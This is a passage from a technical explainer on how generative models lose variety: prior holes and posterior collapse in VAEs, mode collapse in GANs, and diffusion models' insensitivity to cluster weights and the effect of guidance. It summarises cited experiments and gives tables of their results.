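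The same term also discourages the encoder from keeping clusters tight and far apart. Wang (2026), in *When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?*, points out that the divergence from a standard Gaussian grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. With a mixture of Gaussians as the prior, an encoding that matches one component has a divergence of at most $-\log\pi$ from the prior, where $\pi$ is that component's weight, however narrow the component is. For ten equally weighted components, this limit is about 2.3.

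Wang tested this by compressing ten clusters from eight dimensions to two, using the same encoder with each prior. Wang then measured the smallest distance between cluster centres divided by the width of a cluster (twice its standard deviation). This ratio stalled at 1.14 with the Gaussian prior, but averaged 5.0 over three runs with a mixture prior that used the cluster labels. The benefit was much smaller on real data from alanine dipeptide, a small molecule whose shapes fall into three clusters. There the ratio was 0.81 with the Gaussian prior and 1.03 with the mixture prior.

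Wang's pipeline generates latent vectors with a diffusion model trained on the encoded data. According to Wang, this overlap does no harm to ordinary generation and matters only after fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. That conclusion doesn't extend to a plain VAE, which draws latent vectors straight from the prior.

Not all VAEs have prior holes, either. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) found none in standard VAEs for text. Holes appeared once the researchers applied existing remedies for posterior collapse, which suggests that the standard models lacked holes partly because they encoded very little.

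### When the decoder ignores the latent variable

Posterior collapse can affect only some latent coordinates. A collapsed coordinate has a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 for every example, so the decoder performs best by ignoring it.

If every coordinate collapses, the decoder gives the same output distribution for every $z$. If that output is a Gaussian with learned mean and variance, the VAE reduces to a single Gaussian. Its best fit to the two-cluster data is the $N(0, 10)$ from the earlier example. People often keep only the decoder's mean as the sample, in which case every sample would be 0, in the middle of the gap.

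*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a threshold for the decoder's variance above which collapse occurs. The threshold is the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix, which is the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. For the two-cluster data, it is 10. Intuitively, if the decoder treats differences between examples as noise, encoding those differences doesn't improve the training objective.

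Collapse is usually partial. In Demisse's experiments, a standard VAE lost 16 of its 30 latent coordinates on MNIST and 13 of 30 on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. These counts don't directly measure lost variety, because some coordinates collapse when the data can be represented without them. Very powerful decoders are the most prone to collapse, but a decoder that generates an image pixel by pixel, with fresh randomness at each pixel, can produce varied images without using $z$.

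The loss of variety is easier to see on small synthetic datasets with simple decoders. Demisse trained a VAE on two elongated clusters, and it lost all information about one latent coordinate. With four clusters, the encodings and reconstructions varied less than they should have within each cluster. These reconstruction results support the mechanism but don't measure how much variety new samples lose.

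Song, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs*, also say that posterior collapse reduces sample diversity. Their remedy decodes a random latent vector, encodes the result, and penalises any difference from the original vector. On CelebA, the share of active latent coordinates rose from 47% to 100%. Active coordinates affect what the encoder transmits, but making more of them active does not necessarily add missing clusters to the output.

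Fixing collapse can make prior holes worse. Demisse's method reduces the noise that training adds to $\mu$ while leaving the divergence term unchanged, so that more information reaches the decoder. At its strongest reported setting on Omniglot, none of the 30 coordinates collapsed and reconstruction was best, but samples from the prior got worse. A model's score (higher is better) for 256 of these samples was −2167, compared with −1776 at a milder setting. With less noise around each encoded example, training covers less of the latent space. Sharp reconstructions are therefore weak evidence that new samples will be good.

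### Changing the prior

For a given encoder, the aggregate posterior is the ideal prior, since it makes the mismatch zero. But it has one component for every training example, and *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) notes that computing it usually takes too much computation. Most remedies approximate it with something smaller.

*Variational Deep Embedding* (Jiang, Zheng et al., 2017) trains a mixture-of-Gaussians prior together with the VAE. To generate a sample, the model picks a component, draws $z$ from it and decodes $z$. The user has to choose the number of components beforehand. Another widely used option, the VampPrior, learns a few hundred artificial inputs, runs them through the encoder, and uses the resulting Gaussians as its components.

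*VampPrior Unleashed* (Stirn, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026) identifies a conflict in the VampPrior, which takes the widths of the encoder's and the prior's Gaussians from the same network. The encoder needs narrow Gaussians for accurate reconstruction, while a prior with few components needs wide ones to cover the encoded data. Giving the prior its own widths reduced the mismatch in all 36 settings compared on MNIST and clothing images. The paper also lets the component weights vary in a way that favours using few components. On a toy dataset with three clusters, this version used three of its 40 components, whereas a version with equal weights split each cluster among many.

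Stirn and colleagues then replaced the standard Gaussian prior in scVI, a VAE for gene-expression data from single cells. Likelihood improved on five of six cell atlases and was about the same on the sixth, and the latent clusters generally matched the labelled cell types better. Both results concern how the model represents real cells, so they don't show whether generated cells include every type or how many fall between types.

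Chen and Li fitted a Gaussian mixture to the latent vectors of an ordinary autoencoder, then used the frozen mixture as the prior for a VAE. Their plots for two-dimensional data with three clusters show that a standard VAE generates some samples in the gaps between clusters, while the better versions of their method keep samples inside the clusters. Other versions put their samples on a curve running through the three centres. A mixture prior therefore does not guarantee separation, which also depends on how the model connects the prior to the encoder.

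Their image results, measured by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), were also mixed. FID compares real and generated images in the feature space of a pretrained network, and a lower score means a closer match. On MNIST, the standard VAE scored 49.7, the VampPrior 47.8 and one version of the frozen mixture 47.4, but a mixture learned during training scored 58.3. On CelebA the scores, in the same order, were 86.3, 82.8, 80.4 and 87.5. A different mixture model had by far the most accurate reconstructions on both datasets but the worst FID.

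A second-stage model learns the distribution of the encoded data after the VAE is trained, leaving the VAE unchanged. Dutta and colleagues reweighted the standard Gaussian with a learned function that takes low values in holes, and trained a sampler network to draw from the reweighted distribution. The table gives their FID scores, along with results they took from earlier work for a second VAE trained on the latent vectors and for a regularised autoencoder, which is trained without a prior and given one afterwards.

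| | MNIST | CelebA | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard VAE | 19.3 | 48.7 | 108.6 |
| Second VAE on the latent vectors | 18.8 | 49.7 | 109.8 |
| Learned reweighting with a sampler | 9.2 | 39.0 | 77.2 |
| Regularised autoencoder, one Gaussian fitted afterwards | 22.2 | 51.1 | 80.8 |
| Regularised autoencoder, Gaussian mixture fitted afterwards | 8.7 | 48.0 | 74.2 |

The learned reweighting improved samples by changing only the decoder's inputs, which is good evidence that prior mismatch harms samples. Dutta and colleagues' sampler is a continuous map from a Gaussian, so the Lipschitz bound still applies to the combined map of sampler and decoder, but that map can be steeper than the decoder alone.

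Comparing the two autoencoder rows isolates the effect of using a mixture, which cut FID by 61% on MNIST but by only 6% on CelebA and 8% on CIFAR-10. One would expect this pattern if digits form separate clusters and celebrity faces mostly don't. FID can't confirm this explanation, because it combines image quality and coverage in one number. Absolute scores also depend on the set-up. The standard VAE scored 49.7 on MNIST in Chen and Li's experiments and 19.3 in Dutta and colleagues'.

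Another option is to keep the Gaussian prior and train a separate VAE for each cluster. *Deep Generative Clustering with VAEs and Expectation-Maximization* (2025) alternates between assigning examples to VAEs and retraining each VAE on the examples assigned to it. Each decoder then has to cover only one cluster. On MNIST and clothing images, the samples were varied and few came from the wrong class. If two real clusters end up with the same VAE, though, that VAE again has the problem of placing samples between them.

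## How adversarial training abandons clusters

GANs are the models best known for dropping clusters, even though their objective, like a VAE's, penalises a missing cluster under ideal training. The failure is easier to understand if we separate what the objective rewards from what each training step does.

### What the ideal objective rewards

Training a GAN adjusts the discriminator $D$ to raise the objective from the first section, $V(D, G)$, and the generator $G$ to lower it.

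Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the best discriminator for a given generator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)},$$

where $p_g$ is the density of the generated samples. This score is above one half wherever the generator produces too little and below one half wherever it produces too much. With $D^*$ in place, the objective becomes

$$V(D^*, G) = -\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\,\|\,p_g).$$

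The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the average of the KL divergences from each of two distributions to an equal mixture of them. It is zero only if the two distributions match, and it never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69.

Suppose half the data are in cluster A and half in cluster B, far apart. A generator that reproduces A perfectly but produces nothing in B has a JSD of 0.22 from the data, which raises $V$ from −1.39 to −0.95. The best discriminator then scores samples 1/3 in A and 1 in B, so the generator would be rewarded for any sample in B.

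The convergence proof assumes that training can shift probability directly from A to B, but real training moves samples gradually through the space. Suppose a generator produces only two distinct samples, both in A, and training moves one of them toward B. While that sample is in the gap, the best discriminator identifies it as fake with certainty, and the JSD rises from 0.22 to 0.35. The JSD falls to zero only when the sample reaches B. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* (2020) proves that the standard objective has exponentially many local minima of this kind, where the generator has collapsed and any small change makes the objective worse.

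### The best response to a fixed discriminator

In practice the discriminator is rarely optimal, because the two networks take turns updating. While the generator updates, $D$ stays fixed, and the generator's part of the objective is an average with a separate term for each $z$. Each term is lowest when $G(z)$ is at the point where $D$ is highest, so the generator's best response is to put every sample there. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) describes each generator update as a partial collapse towards that point.

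Most GANs use another generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed. The generator raises $\log D(G(z))$ instead of lowering $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$, because the original loss is nearly flat when the discriminator confidently rejects the samples. The generator's best response to a given discriminator is the same under both losses.

Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* explains the problem by the order in which the two networks are optimized. The generator does best by matching the data if the discriminator is optimized in response to it ($\min_G \max_D V$). If the generator is instead optimized against a fixed discriminator ($\max_D \min_G V$), its best output is a single point. Alternating updates don't clearly favour either order.

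For example, suppose the generator starts with 60% of its samples in cluster A and the rest in cluster B, and each network in turn makes its best response to the other. For simplicity, we let the generator jump between clusters.

| | Generated share in A | Generated share in B | Discriminator's score in A | Discriminator's score in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Round 1 | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.33 |
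| Round 2 | 100% | 0% | 0.33 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 0% | 100% | 1 | 0.33 |

If the generator starts with 60% of its samples in cluster A instead of 50%, it collapses entirely onto cluster B in one round and then alternates between the clusters forever. If it moved only a tiny share of its samples before each retraining of the discriminator, the share in A would drift towards 50% and stay close to it. Whether the cycle dies out depends on how fast the generator moves compared with the discriminator.

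*Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2016) explains why a collapsed generator has trouble spreading out again. The discriminator scores each sample separately, so its feedback gives the generator no reason to make samples differ from each other. Once the samples coincide, the discriminator learns to reject that point, but it pushes them all in the same direction, so they move through the space together.

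They also gave a simple game in which gradient descent cycles. One player changes $x$ to lower $xy$, and the other changes $y$ to lower $-xy$. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, but the players circle it without getting closer, even though each always moves downhill on its own loss.

### Eight clusters on a ring

The classic demonstration of this cycling is a toy experiment by Metz and colleagues. Their data came from eight two-dimensional Gaussians, each with a standard deviation of 0.02, spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2, so neighbouring centres were about 76 standard deviations apart. The generator had two hidden layers of 128 units, and the discriminator had one hidden layer.

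The ordinary GAN moved from cluster to cluster around the ring without settling, and it never put a significant share of its samples in more than one cluster at once. *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) reports the same behaviour with six Gaussians.

Other GANs do much better on nearly the same problem. In *PacGAN*, Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017) trained an ordinary GAN, with three hidden layers in the discriminator and four in the generator, on a smaller ring of eight Gaussians. It covered an average of 6.3 of the eight clusters over ten runs. The earlier ring experiment therefore shows that a GAN can cycle endlessly, but not that GANs usually lose clusters this way. A GAN can also settle with some clusters missing.

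### What a limited discriminator can't detect

Even if training reached a point where the discriminator could do no better than guess, the generator might still lack variety. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved this for discriminators with a limited number of weights, $p$. Take $m$ random draws from the data distribution, and consider a generator that produces only those $m$ points, each equally often. If $m$ is at least a constant times

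$$\frac{p \log(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

then with high probability no discriminator of that size can tell this generator from the data by more than $\varepsilon$. (The full formula also involves how sensitive the discriminator is to its weights.)

In the proof, the chance that a given discriminator's average score on the $m$ points differs from its average on the data by more than $\varepsilon$ shrinks exponentially in $m\varepsilon^2$. The number of discriminators that behave noticeably differently grows exponentially in $p\log(p/\varepsilon)$. Once $m\varepsilon^2$ is large enough to outweigh $p\log(p/\varepsilon)$, the same $m$ points will fool all the discriminators at once. Giving the discriminator more training examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

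Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of weights doubles the number of points the generator needs, and halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples it. With a million weights and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 100 million. A generator with that many distinct images would look extremely varied, so the theorem doesn't predict the severe collapse seen in practice. The generator in the proof also doesn't drop large clusters, because its points are random draws from the data. A cluster with 10% of the data gets about 10% of the points.

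Rare clusters are at greater risk. If a generator drops a cluster with 1% of the data and is otherwise accurate, any discriminator that scores samples from 0 to 1 will give real and generated samples average scores at most 0.01 apart. The loss of a larger cluster can also go unnoticed if the discriminator can't represent a function that recognises it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the similar point that a small distance can mean either that the distributions are close or that the discriminators are too weak to separate them.

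Experiments on discriminator size give mixed results. Metz and colleagues used Stacked MNIST, whose images each combine three handwritten digits in separate colour channels. Each of the 1,000 possible combinations counts as a cluster, and a classifier reads the digits to identify it. An ordinary GAN covered 628 clusters with a half-size discriminator but only 31 with a quarter-size one, and larger models covered all 1,000. However, Lin, Khetan and colleagues found little effect when they varied the number of weights by a factor of about ten on a grid of 25 Gaussians. These experiments don't test the theorem directly, since a small discriminator may also be slower to follow the generator.

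Arora and colleagues also proved that a mixture of roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ generators, again ignoring logarithmic factors, can fool every discriminator of size $p$. This led them to train five generators and five discriminators together. On CIFAR-10, the Inception Score, which is higher for recognisable and varied images, rose from 7.16 to 7.72. A single GAN of about the same total size scored 7.34. Some generators tended to fall out of use, so the training loss needed an extra term to keep them all active.

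### Judging samples in batches

If the problem is that the discriminator scores samples one at a time, one remedy is to give it several at once. Salimans and colleagues introduced minibatch discrimination, in which a layer of the discriminator measures how close each sample's features are to those of every other sample in the batch. The layer adds up these closeness values for each sample and passes the total to the next layer. The discriminator can then reject samples for being too alike, which pushes the generator to spread them out.

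PacGAN is simpler because it only enlarges the discriminator's input layer. The discriminator then receives $m$ samples at once, either all real or all generated, and gives them a single score.

Packing penalises missing clusters more than milder errors in cluster proportions. Take ten equal clusters and two faulty generators. One drops two clusters and covers the other eight equally. The other covers all ten but puts 14% of its samples in each of five clusters and 6% in each of the rest. Both have a missing mass of 0.2, and a discriminator given single samples can separate either from the data by at most 0.2 in total variation. With pairs, this limit rises to 0.36 for the first generator and 0.24 for the second. With groups of four, it rises to 0.59 and 0.34.

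On the ring of eight clusters, packing samples in pairs raised the number of clusters covered from 6.3 to 7.9. On the grid of 25, pairs raised it from 17.3 to 23.8, and groups of four raised it to 24.8. The share of samples close to a cluster centre fell slightly on the grid, from 94.8% to 93.6% with groups of four. On Stacked MNIST, packing in pairs raised the number of clusters covered by a standard convolutional GAN from 79 to all 1,000 in each of ten runs.

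Minibatch discrimination was much less reliable in the same experiments. It covered 23.8 clusters on the grid but only 4.3 on the ring, where two of the ten runs covered none. On Stacked MNIST it covered 25 clusters, fewer than the ordinary GAN. Goodfellow's tutorial reports that minibatch discrimination works well but recommends copying the original code exactly, because small changes to the features make it much worse.

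### Looking ahead

Metz and colleagues tried to restore the right order of play by making the generator account for the discriminator's response. Before each generator update, they simulated $K$ training steps of the discriminator, a procedure they called unrolling. They then updated the generator to do well against the resulting discriminator, taking into account how a change in the generator would alter the simulated steps.

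In the two-cluster example, unrolling removes the generator's incentive to move every sample to B. That move is best against the current discriminator, but once the discriminator has adapted, it gives $V = -0.95$, while an even split gives $V = -1.39$, the lowest possible value. On the ring, a GAN with ten unrolling steps quickly spread over all eight clusters and stayed there.

Further tests on the ring suggest that the discriminator's lag was the main problem. Unrolling worked equally well when the generator's updates used the more fully trained discriminator but left out their own effect on the simulated steps. Including that effect mattered only when the discriminator was kept further behind, with five generator updates for each discriminator update. Averaging over several past discriminators, so that old clusters stay rejected, did not visibly improve stability.

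Lin, Khetan and colleagues repeated the Stacked MNIST experiment to compare unrolling with batch methods. The table gives the average number of clusters covered, out of 1,000.

| | Quarter-size discriminator | Half-size discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN, Metz and colleagues | 31 | 628 |
| Ordinary GAN, Lin, Khetan and colleagues | 79 | 488 |
| Unrolling, ten steps | 327 | 817 |
| Minibatch discrimination | 264 | 837 |
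| Packing, two samples | 485 | 841 |
| Packing, four samples | 667 | 820 |

All the remedies helped, and they helped most when the discriminator was small. The comparison between packing and unrolling isn't quite fair, though, because Lin, Khetan and colleagues trained their models five times as long. Unrolling also takes a lot of compute, since the amount needed for each update grows linearly with the number of unrolling steps. A single step was sometimes worse than none. With the half-size discriminator, it reduced coverage from 628 to 524, although the results varied a lot between runs.

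### Changing the distance and regularising the discriminator

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is at its maximum whenever two distributions don't overlap, however far apart they are. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) replaces it with an approximation to the Wasserstein, or Earth Mover, distance. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. If clusters A and B are 20 units apart, a generator that drops one of them is at a Wasserstein distance of 10 from the data. If they are 40 apart, the distance is 20, whereas the JSD is 0.22 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance therefore gives the generator a useful gradient even when its samples are far from the data.

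The discriminator can estimate this distance only if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The original method enforced this by clipping the discriminator's weights to a fixed range. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) replaces clipping with a gradient penalty, which pushes the discriminator's slope towards 1, and reports faster training and better CIFAR-10 samples. The constraint applies to the discriminator, but limiting the generator's steepness, as in the spectral normalisation experiment described earlier, can cause a GAN to drop a cluster.

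*Wasserstein GAN* reports that its loss drastically reduced mode dropping, but the improvement depends on the networks. With networks a quarter of the usual width, Lin, Khetan and colleagues found that a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty covered only 314 of the 1,000 Stacked MNIST clusters. Showing the discriminator samples in pairs raised this to 928. One reason the Wasserstein loss can still miss clusters is that it scores each sample separately, so the generator's best response to a fixed discriminator is still a single point. Arora and colleagues add that a finite network doesn't compute the true Wasserstein distance, and that their result on limited discriminators applies to this loss too.

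Other gradient penalties push the discriminator's slope towards zero, which damps the cycling. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) shows this in a one-dimensional model. All the real data are at 0, the generator produces a single point $\theta$, and the discriminator's score is $\psi x$. With the standard loss and a penalty of strength $\gamma$, training near the equilibrium is governed by the two eigenvalues

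$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - \frac{1}{4}}.$$

Without a penalty, the eigenvalues are purely imaginary, and $\theta$ and $\psi$ circle the equilibrium like the players in the $xy$ game. With any positive $\gamma$, the eigenvalues have negative real parts, so $\theta$ and $\psi$ spiral into the equilibrium. A penalty that pushes the slope towards 1 doesn't have this effect, because the discriminator's slope keeps moving the samples even after they match the data. The result holds only near the equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that a GAN starting far away will reach it.

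### Divergence or dynamics

Goodfellow's tutorial argues that the training procedure is responsible for mode collapse. People have often blamed the Jensen–Shannon divergence, since it behaves somewhat like reverse KL, which penalises missing clusters only lightly. But GANs trained with a loss designed to minimise forward KL still produce only a few clusters, even though forward KL penalises missing ones heavily. GANs also often cover fewer clusters than the model can represent, whereas reverse KL favours covering as many as possible.

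The first argument is strong evidence that changing the nominal divergence is not enough, although the forward-KL loss equals forward KL only when the discriminator is optimal. The second is weaker because it is hard to know how many clusters a generator can represent. A continuous generator with limited steepness either drops clusters or produces samples between them, and the divergence can affect which happens.

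Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, ran an experiment that separates the loss from the stability of training. They compared the standard loss with a relativistic pairing loss, in which the discriminator scores the difference between a generated sample and a real one. They also varied the penalty on the discriminator's slope, applying it either to real samples only or to both real and generated samples. The results on Stacked MNIST were:

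| | Penalty on real samples only | Penalty on real and generated samples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | Training diverged | 693 clusters, reverse KL 0.93 |
| Relativistic pairing loss | Training diverged | 1,000 clusters, reverse KL 0.08 |

Stabilising training was necessary, but a stable GAN with the standard loss still missed 307 clusters, so instability can't be the whole explanation. This is one experiment with small networks and no error bars, but the difference is large.

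The pairing loss removes the traps described earlier. Suppose each generated sample has a fixed real partner, and two samples are in A although one of them has its partner in B. The best discriminator can already separate that sample from its partner perfectly, so moving it into the gap doesn't increase the loss, and the loss falls when it reaches B. *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs* proves that losses of this kind have no bad strict local minima. But gradient descent may still fail to find the path, and Huang and colleagues proved that it doesn't always converge without a penalty.

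The dispute is partly about what "the loss" means. The divergence that a GAN minimises in theory explains little about which clusters it drops. That depends heavily on how the loss changes as individual samples move and how quickly the generator and discriminator adapt to each other.

### Where GANs stand now

Huang and colleagues combined the pairing loss and both penalties with a modern network design to make a GAN called R3GAN. It covered all 1,000 Stacked MNIST clusters, with a reverse KL of 0.029. In their comparison, StyleGAN2 (a widely used image GAN) covered 940 clusters, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty covered 959, and PacGAN covered 992, although PacGAN's original paper reported 1,000. Several earlier models also covered all 1,000, so this benchmark no longer separates the best methods.

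Natural images are a harder test. On CIFAR-10, R3GAN's recall was 0.57, compared with 0.47 for StyleGAN-XL, a larger GAN. On ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, R3GAN's recall at 64 × 64 pixels was 0.59, above the 0.48 of BigGAN-deep, an older GAN, but slightly below the about 0.63 that many diffusion models reach. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on higher-resolution ImageNet or on generating images from text.

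Researchers still treat mode collapse as unsolved. Barsha and Eberle list it among the remaining limits of GANs and identify gaps in the existing remedies, and *One Pass Is Not Enough* (2026) calls it the central concern with adversarial training. GANs remain attractive because they produce a sample in one pass through the network, while diffusion models often need dozens or hundreds. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025), for example, uses R3GAN to generate images of embryos from limited data.

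## How diffusion models and fine-tuned language models lose variety

A diffusion model is trained without a discriminator and doesn't have to separate clusters in a single pass. In experiments by Salmona and colleagues, a diffusion model kept two clusters apart better than a VAE or a GAN did, but it produced two kinds of digit in the wrong proportions.

### Building a sample in small steps

Training begins by adding noise to real examples. In the version that Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, describe, a noisy example is

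$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is a real example, $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. The network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\epsilon$. With squared error, its best prediction is the average of all the noise vectors that could have produced $x_t$. Dividing that average by $-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ gives the score, $\nabla \log p_t(x)$, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. The score points in the direction in which the density rises fastest.

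To generate a sample, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps guided by the score. Stochastic samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step, while deterministic ones don't. Flow-matching models work like deterministic samplers but use a learned velocity instead of the score.

Because the stretching compounds from step to step, many gentle steps can add up to the very steep map that separate clusters require.

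The training objective also discourages the model from dropping clusters, because every training example contributes directly to the loss. *Connecting Score Matching, Maximum Likelihood, and Expectation-Maximization in Mixed Linear Regression* (Luo and Hashemi, 2026) builds on a known identity that links this loss, summed over all noise levels, to the likelihood of the data. The loss therefore penalises a missing cluster heavily, as a VAE's objective does.

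### Why the score barely depends on cluster weights

Near one of two distant clusters, the density is almost exactly $\pi_1 p_1(x)$, where $\pi_1$ is the cluster's share of the data and $p_1$ describes its shape. The score is the gradient of the log density, $\log \pi_1 + \log p_1(x)$, and taking the gradient removes $\log \pi_1$ because it is a constant. So the score near a cluster depends on the cluster's shape but hardly on its share of the data. *Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) pointed this out for models that learn the score of the data without added noise.

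Lütke Schwienhorst, Klein and Lederer (2026), in *Diffusion-based Denoising Beats Vanilla Score Matching in Parameter Estimation*, give an exact formula for two Gaussian clusters with unit variance. If $f_\theta$ is the mixture that gives the first cluster weight $\theta$, and $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the densities of the two clusters, then the scores for weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ by

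$$|\theta - \theta'|\;\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|\;\frac{\phi_1(x)\,\phi_2(x)}{f_\theta(x)\,f_{\theta'}(x)},$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the centres. The fraction is tiny unless $x$ is about equally far from both centres, and distant clusters have almost no data there.

The table compares the scores for two mixtures with centres at −5 and 5, one with 50% of the data on the right and the other with 80%. The last three rows use noisy data with $\sqrt{\alpha_t} = 0.2$, which moves the centres to −1 and 1 and leaves the spread of each cluster at 1.

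| | Score with 50% on the right | Score with 80% on the right |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, left centre | 0 | 0 |
| No noise, midpoint | 0 | 3.0 |
| No noise, right centre | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy, left centre | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Noisy, midpoint | 0 | 0.60 |
| Noisy, right centre | −0.24 | −0.07 |

Without noise, the two scores differ by more than 0.2 only within about half a unit of the midpoint, where there are about three data points in a million. A network could be wrong there with almost no effect on its loss. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) plots the same effect at a low noise level, where the score curves stay nearly identical as the left cluster's weight varies from 0.2 to 0.8. The paper calls this problem mode blindness.

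### How noise brings the weights back

With enough noise the clusters overlap, and their weights change the score where there is plenty of data. In the noisy rows of the table, the score of the mixture with 80% on the right pushes further to the right at all three points. During generation, this push determines how many samples end up in each cluster. Once the noise has fallen and the clusters have separated, later steps mostly move samples within the cluster they have reached.

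Lütke Schwienhorst and colleagues measured how much this helps with a statistical estimation problem. They drew 100 points from a two-Gaussian mixture with known centres, estimated the weight of one cluster, and repeated this with 20 datasets. For a true weight of 0.3, the mean squared errors were:

| Centres | Score matching without noise | Score matching across noise levels | Maximum likelihood |
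|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0.0074 | 0.0065 | 0.0049 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.1062 | 0.0035 | 0.0038 |
| −5 and 5 | 0.1329 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

With centres at −5 and 5, the typical error without noise is about 0.36, too large for a useful estimate of a weight of 0.3. Using all noise levels reduces the error to 0.04, about what you would expect from the randomness of 100 draws. Lütke Schwienhorst and colleagues also proved an error bound for the method that uses all noise levels. The bound doesn't grow with the distance between clusters, provided the noising process runs long enough to bring them together.

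This experiment assumes that only the weight is unknown. Luo and Hashemi studied a regression problem with two groups in which both the weights and the positions are unknown. They proved that score matching across noise levels is as accurate as maximum likelihood for large samples. But at any fixed noise level, the training signal for the weights vanishes as the groups move apart.

A diffusion model uses a neural network instead of a formula with one unknown weight, so these results don't guarantee that it will get the weights right. Dennehy and colleagues tested trained networks on images of 1s and 8s, each compressed to 12 numbers. In the training data, 40% of the images were 1s. With 100 sampling steps, the share of generated images that a classifier identified as 1s was within 1% of the true value.

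The researchers then kept the trained network but changed the noise schedule so that the sampler took coarser steps through the noise levels at which the cluster weights matter. The relative error rose to 31%, or about 12 percentage points, but the digits looked about as good as before. With Gaussian clusters and an exact formula for the score, the weights again became less accurate while the centres and shapes of the clusters stayed accurate, so coarse steps alone can cause wrong proportions.

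*Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026) argues more pessimistically that score-based models fail exponentially at estimating cluster weights when clusters are far apart or data are scarce, because too few noisy examples cross between clusters. The results above support this claim for a single low noise level but not for a full range of levels. For real models, the most important factor is whether training and sampling sufficiently emphasize the intermediate levels.

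### Other errors in diffusion models

The choice of sampler can also affect variety in other ways. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) found in *How I Met Your Bias* that changing only the sampler's settings could amplify or reduce a bias learned from the training data. They tested this on several image datasets and on Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model.

In *On the Collapse Errors Induced by the Deterministic Sampler for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2025) found that deterministic samplers crowd samples into small regions, sometimes inside a single cluster. They trained models on 20,000 images from each of CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The generated images looked good, but some shared a background colour, face direction or apparent gender with their near neighbours in the generated set. Neighbours from a stochastic sampler or the training data were less alike.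 The researchers attribute the problem to networks learning the score at low noise at the expense of accuracy at high noise.

Diffusion models can also bridge clusters. In the example with centres at −5 and 5, the true score rises from −4.4 to 4.4 within one unit around the midpoint, which pushes samples quickly out of the gap. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes bridging to networks that smooth out such sharp changes. A smoother score pushes samples more weakly, so some are still in the gap when generation ends.

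Diffusion models may also learn some classes poorly if training stops too soon. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) finds that they learn classes with more internal variance, or with centres closer to the origin, earlier than others. *Entropy-Controlled Flow Matching* gives a toy example with eight Gaussians in which a model trained with standard flow matching generates too few samples from several clusters. Limiting how fast the samples could concentrate preserved all eight.

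### Guidance trades variety for a closer match

Most people who use an image generator want a picture that matches a prompt, and guidance makes the match closer. In the most common form, the network computes one score with the prompt and another without it, and the sampler moves further in the direction of the difference. An older form uses a classifier that estimates how likely it is that an image $x$ belongs to the requested class $c$. In both cases, the sampler aims roughly for the distribution

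$$p(x|c)\;p(c|x)^s,$$

up to a constant, where $s$ is the strength of the guidance.

Suppose a class has two equally common clusters, and the second contains less obvious examples of the class. For typical images, the classifier gives the class a probability of 0.9 in the first cluster and 0.5 in the second. Without guidance, each cluster should get half of the samples. The second cluster's share falls to 36% with $s = 1$ and to 9% with $s = 4$.

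Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, measured this trade-off with classifier guidance on ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels:

| Guidance strength | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

At the strongest guidance setting, recall fell by about half. This drop doesn't show whether guidance removed whole clusters or only their edges. The user can reduce the loss of variety by lowering the guidance strength, without retraining the model.

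### Distillation into a single step

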